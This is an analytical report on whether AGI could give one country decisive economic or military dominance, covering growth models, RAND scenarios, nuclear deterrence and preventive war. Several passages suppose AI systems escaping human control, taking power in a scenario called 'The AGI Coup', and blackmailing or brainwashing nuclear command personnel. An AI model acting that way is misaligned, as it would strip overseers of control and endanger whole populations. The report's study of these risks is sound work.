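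If Ding is right, having the best AI models matters less than how many businesses learn to use AI well. *AI’s Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the use of AI "fairly independent" of its development. It cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 percent of people in the countries studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, and the United States ranked twenty-fourth. But the estimate counts a person who asks a chatbot for recipes the same as one who uses it to run a factory, so it is a poor measure of economic gains.

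Ding's history could also be a poor guide to AGI. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to learn new skills and rebuild their factories, and an AI that could do most cognitive work could do much of the learning and redesign for them. There was little sign of this in February 2026. Pruet and colleagues estimated then that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written, but they thought that either AI was still not capable enough to change the foundations of national power, or nobody had yet found the right methods. The first factories to use electricity had a similar problem, because their owners replaced the central steam engine with electric motors and left the rest of the factory as it was.

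### From capability to power

CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The first is faster economic growth, and the second is influence over the world's information, which a country might gain if billions of people got their news and advice from its AI. The third is new military capabilities, and the fourth is AI that escapes its developers' control or acts against their wishes on a large scale. The fifth is indirect political effects, such as unrest after AI puts many people out of work.

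The last two could easily make the leading country weaker. A state that deployed AGI first would be the first to face mass unemployment, and possibly the first to lose control of its systems. CNAS wants Washington to prepare programs to cushion the effects on Americans, partly to prevent social breakdown.

CNAS also stresses that AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. A state with AGI would need to find valuable tasks for it to do, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. An AGI that designs warships as well as the best naval architects adds little to a navy whose shipyards are already full. In some cases, CNAS thinks, a state might not be able to turn AGI into dominance at all.

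### How fast would the leader have to grow?

Suppose a country produces 26 percent of world output, close to the American share, and starts to grow faster than everyone else. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's starts at 26/74, or about 0.35. The country produces half of world output when this ratio reaches 1, and 90 percent when it reaches 9. If the country grows 30 percent a year and the rest of the world 3 percent, the ratio is multiplied by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The country then passes half of world output in about four and a half years and 90 percent in about fourteen.

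| Leader's annual growth | Growth in the rest of the world | Years to half of world output | Years to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3% | 3 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 3% | 4.5 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 13 | 41 |
| 6% | 3% | 36 | 113 |

If the leader's economy grew 6 percent a year, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country, it would need 36 years to reach half of world output and more than a century to reach 90 percent. China grew faster than that for decades and still produces less than a fifth of world output at market exchange rates.

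Most forecasts support the 6 percent case or something slower. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could make some countries pull away from the others as the Industrial Revolution did, and collects estimates of how much AI will add to GDP. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects 0.9 to 1.6 percent in the United States over ten years, and Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent worldwide. The highest conventional estimate, by Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, is 20 to 45 percent for the United States over ten years.

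These figures are total gains, so the annual gains are much smaller. A gain of 45 percent over ten years adds about 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, enough to raise a country's growth from 2 percent a year to about 6. If only the United States received this gain, its share of world output would rise from 26 to about 34 percent. With Goldman Sachs's 7 percent gain, its share would rise to about 27 percent. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2025), also supports the 6 percent case. In its model, autonomous AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points.

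The Council says the lowest estimates already seem too low, because AI investment alone added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. But that figure covers spending on things like data centers and doesn't include any productivity gains from using them. Construction can raise GDP for a few years even if the buildings turn out to be of little use.

Growth of 30 percent a year would require a different kind of AI. The Council cites the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated in 2001 that growth would rise to 45 percent a year or more if machines could do every human task. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, agrees that such AI would bring "absolutely explosive growth" but covers only narrower systems. The chapter therefore mostly leaves out the kind of AI most likely to produce the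 global dominance the administration talks about.

Hanson's figure is also for the whole world. If every country grows at the same rate, each one's share of world output stays the same, so the leader gains share only until the others start growing as fast. If the leader grew 30 percent a year and the rest of the world matched that rate after five months, roughly China's present lag in AI models, the leader's share would settle at 28 percent. A one-year delay would bring it to 31 percent, and a two-year delay to 36 percent. The leader would need to keep the technology to itself for four and a half years to reach half of world output.

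### Could an economic lead feed on itself?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could make larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. A country cannot normally use extra income to create millions of adult workers, but with AGI and robots it could add the equivalent labor. More output would pay for more labor, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, so an economy twice as large as another grows twice as fast. The larger country eventually produces more than 99 percent of the two countries' combined output.

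Such a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the argument speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Davidson also raises several objections to the argument. The rest of the world could trade and grow as a single bloc. With three-quarters of world output, that bloc would outgrow the United States, so a country would have to start with more than half. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. But Britain started with such a small share that it never came close to producing half of the world's output, so its experience doesn't show that any country could. A coalition would have an easier time, because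 the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

The objection that worries Davidson most is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can buy, steal or reverse-engineer its products. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. If American AI could tell German workers how to make advanced robots in German factories, both sides would profit, but the robots, and any robots they built, would be in Germany. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place abroad even if American AI is far ahead.

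Washington could forbid such sales, but a ban would make Americans poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese AI companies. It would also shut out friendly democracies. Davidson thinks a government would do this only in unusual circumstances, for instance if a small group had seized power with the help of obedient AI, or if a group of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of such an alliance might hesitate too, because a majority of them could later shut out the rest.

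One reader disagreed in a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that if AI did all the research, no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good answer to spying, but it does less to answer Davidson's point about trade, because a country that sells robots cannot stop its customers from studying them.

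Davidson adds that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. The leader would have to be far ahead already, or seize far more than its share of those resources before others could stop it.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead fades and when it grows. His model tracks the gaps between two rival blocs in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. The follower tends to catch up in each. But better AI leads to wider use, wider use teaches developers how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

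When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on whether these feedbacks widen the gaps in quality and use faster than catching up closes them. Suppose each gap would close at a rate of 20 percent a year if left alone. The lead then grows by itself if the strengths of the two feedbacks between use and quality multiply to more than 0.04, the product of the two closing rates. In one of Sytsma's examples, each feedback has a strength of 0.9, meaning that every point of advantage in use adds 0.9 points a year to the advantage in quality, and vice versa. Their product is 0.81. Scarce hardware slows the leader in that example, but a six-month head start still becomes an enormous income gap within 20 years, even though the AI is no more productive than a person and there is no intelligence explosion.

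Nobody knows how strong these feedbacks would be. Sytsma tries values from 0 to 1 because there is no precedent to measure, so his simulations can't show how likely a permanent lead is. He also assumes that AGI can replace any human worker and works reliably. His advice is more useful. He says the country behind should act early, while the gap is small, because closing a large gap is much harder, especially if AI has begun to improve itself.

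### What could hold the leader back

The leader's economy would have to more than triple to pass half of world output in four and a half years. Sytsma estimates that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data center 1.25 to 5.5 years. Some of the plants the leader needed would therefore still be under construction at the end of that period. Davidson guesses that after AGI the stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year, which would remove this limit. But people would have to make the first generation of robots in ordinary factories.

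Automating only part of the economy would not be enough. If AI did half of all work instantly and at no cost, and the other half took as long as before, output could at most double once everyone had moved to the remaining work. Doubling its output would raise a country's share of the world total from 26 to 41 percent, and growth would then slow again. To keep growing at 30 percent, the leader would have to automate construction, mining, transport and care as well.

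Energy is another limit. CFR cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centers could more than double their electricity use by 2030, with the United States and China accounting for 80 percent of the increase. China has more generating capacity, so it is in a better position to supply the extra power. An economy that tripled in size would also need power for its new factories and robots, unless it became far more efficient.

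Regulation and public opinion could slow the leader even if it had the power and the factories. Some American states have pushed back against new data centers because of worries about living costs, jobs and the environment, and companies have increasingly looked abroad for sites. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within about five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. If that happened, voters might demand limits on AI. Businesses can also be slow to adopt AI. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27 percent did not use it and only 7 percent used it significantly.

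Other countries could also withhold what the leader needs. Nvidia depends on China for critical minerals, and no single country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that if the United States suddenly stopped trading, output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere, which would leave the American share unchanged. He thinks a country might accept a few weeks or months of this for lasting dominance. But the United States could lose more than the others, because the Netherlands could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines and China could cut off its minerals while the two kept trading with each other. They would do best to act early, before the leader could make everything itself, and a threat might be enough to make it share its AI.

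Construction times and public opposition mostly delay growth, and AI good enough to run factories might eventually overcome them. Trade and copying are harder to overcome for a country trying to outgrow the world, because they spread its growth to other countries. The United States led the information technology revolution, which by one estimate had raised its GDP by about 14 percent by 2010, but its share of world output today is about the same as it was in 2006.

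### One leader or several

Who develops AGI, and how many others can do the same, would affect the distribution of power as much as the pace of growth would. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (July 2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight possible futures, four with several developers in a close race and four with one clear leader. They interviewed 26 people, mostly AI experts, and chose scenarios for the size of their effects, without claiming that any was likely.

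| Scenario | Development of AGI | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Dispersed | The United States and its allies |
| Cold War 2 | Dispersed | The United States and China, roughly equal |
| The Wild Frontier | Dispersed | Many states, companies and other groups |
| The Corked Bottle | Dispersed, then restricted by treaty | The same rivals as before |
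| The New '90s | Centralized | The United States |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Centralized | China, as American influence shrinks |
| The AGI Coup | Centralized | AI systems that have escaped human control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Centralized, then halted by conflict | Unclear |

"The New '90s" comes closest to a unipolar world. American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government, which takes direct control of development because AI turns out to help attackers more than defenders. Rivals get AGI more than a year later and are years behind in using it. American AI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, and the resulting growth strengthens the armed forces. The US government decides who else may use the technology.

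In "Cold War 2", the U.S. and Chinese governments also try to deny each other chips and research, but fail. AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and both countries do. They then compete to make other countries dependent on their systems. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's adversaries, even though it ends in a tie, because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge.

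Both scenarios therefore include export controls and good security, but differ in whether these succeed. The current evidence fits "Cold War 2" better. Chinese models are months behind, not more than a year, and the United States still depends on foreign machines and minerals, while "The New '90s" requires it to be far more self-reliant. However, the American advantage in computing power is much larger than in "Cold War 2", and it would matter more if growth came to depend on how many AI workers a country could run.

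In Pavel and colleagues' scenarios, centralized development doesn't always produce a dominant state. It ends with AI out of control in one scenario and with conflict in another. A state can also become dominant when development is dispersed. In their first scenario, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the Americans and their allies put it to use faster and restrict China's access to chips, so their lead grows. This is much closer to Ding's theory than to the leading-sector account, because the winners are the countries that use AGI best after several have invented it. The outcome also depends on the allies staying together, and Pavel and colleagues admit that they don't know whether a technical lead would bring the advantage they assume. A country that followed quickly might get most of the benefits.

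## Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Even a country that produced most of the world's output could not safely invade one that could destroy its cities. An economic lead therefore gives a country no control over nuclear-armed rivals unless it can also use AI to defeat their weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first strike. A full-scale attack on a state with this capability is close to suicidal.

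### Why a weak state can deter a strong one

The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he says the bomb changed world politics because a state can use it on an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. A nuclear state can hold off an invader without a large population or an advanced economy. Before 1945, a state without strong allies ultimately needed both to field large enough forces.

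North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has not even been able to stop the North Korean nuclear program.

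North Korea's case doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, though. Nobody invaded it in the half century before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had China as an ally, and its conventional weapons could devastate Seoul, as Fearon acknowledges. Russia may be a better example. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most.

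Fearon compares a conflict between major powers in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skillful side wins. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength. Kim Jong Un would probably run greater risks to stay in power than the United States would to remove him. AI could make a country much better at fighting, but it would not make the country care more about the outcome.

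### Two degrees of superiority

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present the best-known opposing view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They distinguish two advantages a state might gain from an AI-designed "superweapon". With "subnuclear dominance", it could project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it would overturn the nuclear balance and could do what it liked with its rivals. They compare the only state with superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and they want states to deter any bid for such a monopoly by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects.

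Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over other nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues name several inventions that might produce one, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could not hide, but they do not show that anyone could build them. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, group the possibilities into three routes. An attacker could find and destroy all of a rival's weapons, build defenses against its missiles, or disable the systems its leaders would use to order a launch.

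### Finding every weapon

Missile silos stay in one place, so an attacker knows where to aim. Submarines and the missile trucks that Russia and China can move around are much harder to find, but AI looks well suited to the search. Armed forces already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read. AI could search these for missile trucks, using what is known about how the trucks look and operate. To find submarines, it could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s cheap AI engineering could make it affordable to watch the oceans with large constellations of satellites and then follow submarines with underwater drones.

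The state being watched can respond in many ways, some of them very simple. It can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks, jam sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater. Few of these require AI as good as the leading state's. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

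Defenders do not always respond quickly, and even a superpower can leave part of its nuclear force exposed for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even so, Winter-Levy says the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

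Edward Geist of RAND doubts more generally that AI could find everything. Lin (2025) explains his two main arguments in a review that shares the title of Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. The first is that sensor readings may be faulty, or an enemy may have planted them. Deciding which to ignore takes a theory about the enemy, and more readings of uncertain quality cannot supply one. The second, from computer science, is that many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same readings. As readings accumulate, the work of finding the arrangement that fits them all can grow faster than any computer's capacity to do it. If the answer takes years to compute, it cannot be used to locate a truck that moves every night.

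Lin, who admires the book, points out two limits to the second argument: it applies to the worst case, while most real cases may be easier, and an approximate answer takes far less computing than a perfect one. But an approximate answer is much less useful for planning a first strike, because an attacker who misses one submarine could lose several cities. The worst case is also more likely when a clever opponent is trying to bring it about. Geist expects states to use AI to do this, with what he calls "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes these as systems of deception that combine deepfakes with false radio and radar signals. Geist's case seems stronger on deception than on the limits of computers, since faster machines would not help an attacker who believed false data.

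### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's 50 missile launchers, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 percent chance against each.

| Reliability against each target | Chance of destroying all 50 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
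|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | almost zero |
| 99% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.98% | 99% | 96% |

The last column shows why a worried state might build more launchers. Decoys don't change these probabilities, but they force the attacker to use more weapons. Hitting 50 real launchers hidden among 150 convincing fakes takes four times as many weapons as hitting the 50 without decoys.

The attacker would also have to know how reliable its weapons were. To be 95 percent confident, from tests alone, that it could destroy each target 99.98 percent of the time, it would need about 15,000 trials without a failure, against targets that behaved like the enemy's. It could never rehearse on the enemy's real forces. Fearon considers this one of the main obstacles, because a first strike would combine thousands of uncertain steps that nobody had ever tried together. He does not see how even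 a superintelligence could estimate the odds. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty.

In reality, successes and failures would not be independent. If the only thing that could go wrong were a hidden software flaw with a 1 percent chance of ruining the entire attack, each target would still face a 99 percent chance of destruction. But the chance of destroying all 50 would also be 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent if the outcomes were independent. The other 1 percent of the time, the whole arsenal would survive. Links between targets can therefore help an attacker. If all 50 launchers received their orders through the same faulty equipment, for example, one cyberattack might disable them all. A state can protect itself by keeping several kinds of weapon that communicate in different ways.

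Some strategists think an attacker could benefit from destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying nine-tenths of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining tenth could still do terrible damage. But American policy has long leaned toward "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could matter without being nearly perfect. At 90 percent reliability, an average of five of the 50 launchers would survive. A leader at peace would be unlikely to accept five nuclear strikes for any gain, but one who believed that nuclear war was about to start anyway might.

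### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defenses could make up for an imperfect first strike, but only if they were extremely good. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A system with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead would stop all 200 only about 13 percent of the time.

Current systems fall far short of that standard. An intercontinental missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in less than 30 minutes, often with decoys that are much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

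Leopold Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to solve this problem by mass-producing interceptors. Pimpale presents a more careful version that does not depend on robots. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to overwhelm the defense. But if AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defense would have the advantage. A country with a large lead in AI could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

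Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add cheap decoys. His evidence supports a saving of less than tenfold. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for half to two-thirds of spending, so removing those costs would make their products two to three times cheaper. He thinks defense firms and their suppliers could save more because they spend heavily on testing and compliance. Even so, a hundredfold cut would require AI to transform manufacturing as well. The example also assumes the rival's costs stay the same, which is unlikely if its AI is only months behind.

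Even a perfect missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. States could also hide weapons near their targets before a war began. Fearon grants that an AI might in theory detect every such attempt, but suggests that this would be an extraordinary feat. The AI would have to detect every attempt at every port and along every coast and border, and its owner could not be sure that it had.

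### Disabling the chain of command

An attacker that could prevent anyone from ordering a missile launch might not need to find submarines or shoot down missiles. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could strike command posts especially quickly. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. Such hacking might delay retaliation long enough for an attacker to hunt down the remaining weapons.

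Nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems. Some countries' bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where a direct nuclear hit might not reach them. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send a launch order even if its leaders were dead, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

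Fearon suggests separating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and protecting messages with random codes on paper. He points out that hacking would probably disable weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because a failed attempt might look like the start of a nuclear war.

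He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in a world with such an AI. But blackmail is much more ordinary than brainwashing. Spies have used it to recruit people for centuries, and an AI would not need godlike powers to do it better. It would need to control enough people in several separate chains of command at the same moment, without any of them confessing, which is far harder than stealing a secret.

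Protecting the chain of command has its own dangers. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may give junior officers the authority to launch, or keep its weapons ready to fire as soon as its sensors detect an attack. Both measures make retaliation more certain and accidents more likely. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to automate nuclear decisions in dangerous ways.

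### How much do recent AI results change?

Several of these replies assume that problems which have defeated people for decades will stay hard, but in some fields AI has already made such problems much easier. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, gives the example of predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins. At the rate of progress from 1994 to 2016, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to match the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Modest changes to a nuclear warhead, by contrast, typically take a decade. The paper warns that a rival with much faster science might find ways around American weapons before the United States could modify them.

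The evidence has become stronger since then. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues called it an open question whether AI could make surprising discoveries of its own. OpenAI's models have since made such discoveries in mathematics, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos as a demonstration that AI can find unknown weaknesses in software. Winter-Levy mentions an expert's forecast that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That forecast deserves less confidence now, because AI might do 20 years of research at the old pace in much less time. For example, Pruet and colleagues note that a higher-temperature superconductor could make sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, and that researchers are already using AI to look for one.

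An AI can easily check its answers when it looks for proofs or software flaws, but not when it plans a first strike. Generous and colleagues explain that when checking is easy, it makes sense to try an enormous number of ideas, since a single success is enough. In a first strike, a single failure could be enough for the attacker to lose a city, and the first full test would be the war itself. The lack of a full test does not protect every part of the deterrent, because a navy can try out a new sensor on its own submarines and hackers can practice on copies of common equipment. Recent results therefore weaken the claim that nobody will invent a much better detector, but they are much weaker evidence that a leader could trust thousands of new devices to work together the first time.

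Even the Los Alamos paper, which treats the threat as very serious, does not predict the end of deterrence by retaliation. It argues that upgrades alone probably could not save the present forces, and recommends preparing many different ways to strike back, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. It concludes that a country that constantly innovated could probably always retaliate, but would risk starting an arms race.

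Hendrycks and colleagues end their list of possible superweapons with "unknown unknowns". Fearon objects that every defense can be defeated on paper if we may imagine an AI with any power that physics allows, and that no sensible policy follows from such an exercise. His objection is fair as advice to governments, but it gives little reason to think that unpleasant surprises are unlikely.

The most important uncertainty is probably speed. Rivals can restore their second-strike forces if they have time, so the danger comes when one side's AI improves faster than the other side can adapt. Satellites and interceptors take years to build, and rivals can see them being deployed. With a lead of about five months, the United States could not finish such projects before China had similar AI. A sudden improvement in analyzing data that a state already collects is more worrying, because its rivals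 might not know they had become vulnerable. An intelligence explosion would make such a period of vulnerability more likely.

Even if AI made a disarming strike possible, a leader would still have to decide to order one. The United States did not use its early monopoly on the atomic bomb to attack the Soviet Union. A strike today would mean launching hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on a new computer system. Pimpale replies that a state able to disarm its rivals could get most of what it wanted by threatening to do so. But the threat would work only if the rival believed it, and a rival with hidden weapons would know more about them than the state making the threat.

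### What a lead could win without a first strike

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance could matter a great deal against the other 180 or so. Fearon expects AI to help armies take or defend territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Faster and more accurate targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could clear every intruder from its own networks while shutting down its enemy's communications would have an even larger advantage, at least briefly.

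Fearon guesses that AI will favor defenders if both sides have it. Attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors make them easier to hit, much as drones have helped Ukraine stall Russian advances. This is less reassuring for a country without comparable AI. He also thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which would depend more on politics and organization than on having the best model.

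Many states without nuclear weapons rely on nuclear-armed allies to protect them. Fearon's auction suggests that this protection would become less credible, because the protector would have to risk its own cities for something that matters more to its ally than to itself. If conventional forces could no longer hold off an AI-equipped attacker, the protector would have to threaten nuclear war sooner, and the ally might doubt that it would. Some allies would then have a strong reason to build their own bombs. If they succeeded, the dominant state would face more countries it could not safely attack.

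A state with subnuclear dominance could use only some of its strength against nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. They class it as subnuclear because it leaves the country's nuclear forces intact. But a government whose people had lost power and water might think the country's survival was at stake and threaten a nuclear response. The attacker would have to avoid any attack that its victim would risk nuclear war over, and it could easily misjudge which attacks those were.

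Winning a conventional war is also different from governing the loser. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. A state far ahead in AI might hold conquered territory more easily than past occupiers did. American voters tired of the casualties and cost of those wars, and robots might reduce both. Automated surveillance could also make it harder for a resistance movement to organize. But the leading state would still have to bargain with a country as poor as North Korea over anything that country's leaders would risk a nuclear war to keep.

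## Would fear of a rival's lead cause a war?

A government that thinks a rival's AI might soon be able to defeat its nuclear weapons has a reason to attack while it still can, even without proof. Political scientists call this a preventive war, which one side starts because it expects to be weaker later. It differs from a preemptive war, in which the attacker strikes first because it thinks the enemy is about to attack.

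A deliberate preventive war between the United States and China over AI looks unlikely, mainly because it could turn nuclear. Smaller attacks, such as sabotage of a data center, are easier to imagine, and one could lead to a war that neither government planned.

### Why a promise would not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. Sometimes neither side knows how strong or determined the other is, and each has a reason to bluff. But states can also fight when they know everything about each other, because of a commitment problem. A rising state may offer generous terms today, but it will be able to demand better ones once it is stronger, and no world government can make it keep its promise. *Commitment Problems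 and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states might prefer a reliable guarantee to a war, but both know that any guarantee the rising state gave would be worthless once it was dominant.

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once an American victory is certain, but by then China would have no way to enforce it, and its leaders can foresee this. Even if they trusted the president who made the offer, they would have to trust every later president too.

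### When would an attack pay?

A simple version of Powell's model shows what the decision depends on. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. If δ is 0.9, all the periods together are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ), or 10. The declining state would win a war now with probability p₁, and a later war with the lower probability p₂. The winner takes everything from then on. The declining state loses c from the fighting itself, in the same units.

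If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

p₁/(1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, it can get at most 1 today, because its rival cannot concede more than everything there is to divide. From the next period on, the rival is stronger and concedes only enough to keep the declining state from fighting, which is p₂/(1 − δ) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[p₂/(1 − δ) − c].

The declining state attacks if attacking is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms gives the condition

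p₁ − δp₂ > (1 − δ)[1 + (1 − δ)c].

The left side is large when the state's chance of winning is about to fall sharply, and the right side grows with the cost of war. A rising state would like to avoid war by offering its rival concessions, but it can offer at most 1 today, and its rival won't believe promises of more later. If p is going to fall far enough, no offer will be adequate.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. The left side is then 0.41. The state attacks if c is 1, because the right side is only 0.11, but not if c is 50, because the right side rises to 0.6.

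For costs between these two, the formula makes war look more attractive than it is. It assumes that the declining state would be willing to fight later, but once c is greater than p₂/(1 − δ), which is 1 in this example, a later war would cost more than the state could expect to win, so it would do better to give in and get nothing. Waiting is then worth 1 and attacking is worth 5 − c, so attacking is better than waiting only if c is below 4. A state that expected its position to collapse would therefore accept a war that cost up to 40 percent of everything at stake, now and in the future.

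Powell's own condition makes war harder to justify. He considers the most the rising state could credibly promise, which is everything it could not win by fighting. If war costs both sides the same, the highest acceptable cost in this example drops from 4 to about 1.6. He also considers wars that destroy a fraction of what the two states are fighting over. If the states care about the future almost as much as the present, then by his formula even a fall in the chance of winning from 50% to zero would justify a war only if the war destroyed less than a third of the stakes.

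A nuclear war between great powers would destroy much more than that. A rational government would therefore attack a nuclear-armed rival only if it expected the fighting to stay limited. The model also rests on a bleak view of the weaker state's future. A country that kept its second-strike capability could refuse demands that threatened its vital interests, however far behind it fell in AI, so it would have less reason to gamble on war.

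### Doubt about whether AGI will arrive

No government knows p₂, so the declining state has to estimate it, and the estimate depends on whether it expects its rival to build AGI. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that AGI will cut its chance of winning to 10 percent, and that otherwise its chance will stay at 50 percent. Its estimate of p₂, averaged over the two cases, is 0.5 − 0.4q. If q is 10 percent, p₂ is 0.46 and the left side of the condition falls from 0.41 to 0.086. This is below 0.11, so the state waits even though its losses from a war would be small.

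| Cost of war (c) | Cost as a share of everything at stake | Probability of AGI above which an attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 30% | 44% |
| 4 or more | 40% or more | An attack never pays |

A government that only half believes in AGI might therefore start a war if it expected small losses, but not if it expected large ones. This is hard to apply to AI because victory in the model wins everything, and the attacks that carry small losses would not. An attacker might lose very little by ruining a training run with a cyberattack, but that would delay the rival by weeks or months, and the attacker would soon have to decide whether to do it again.

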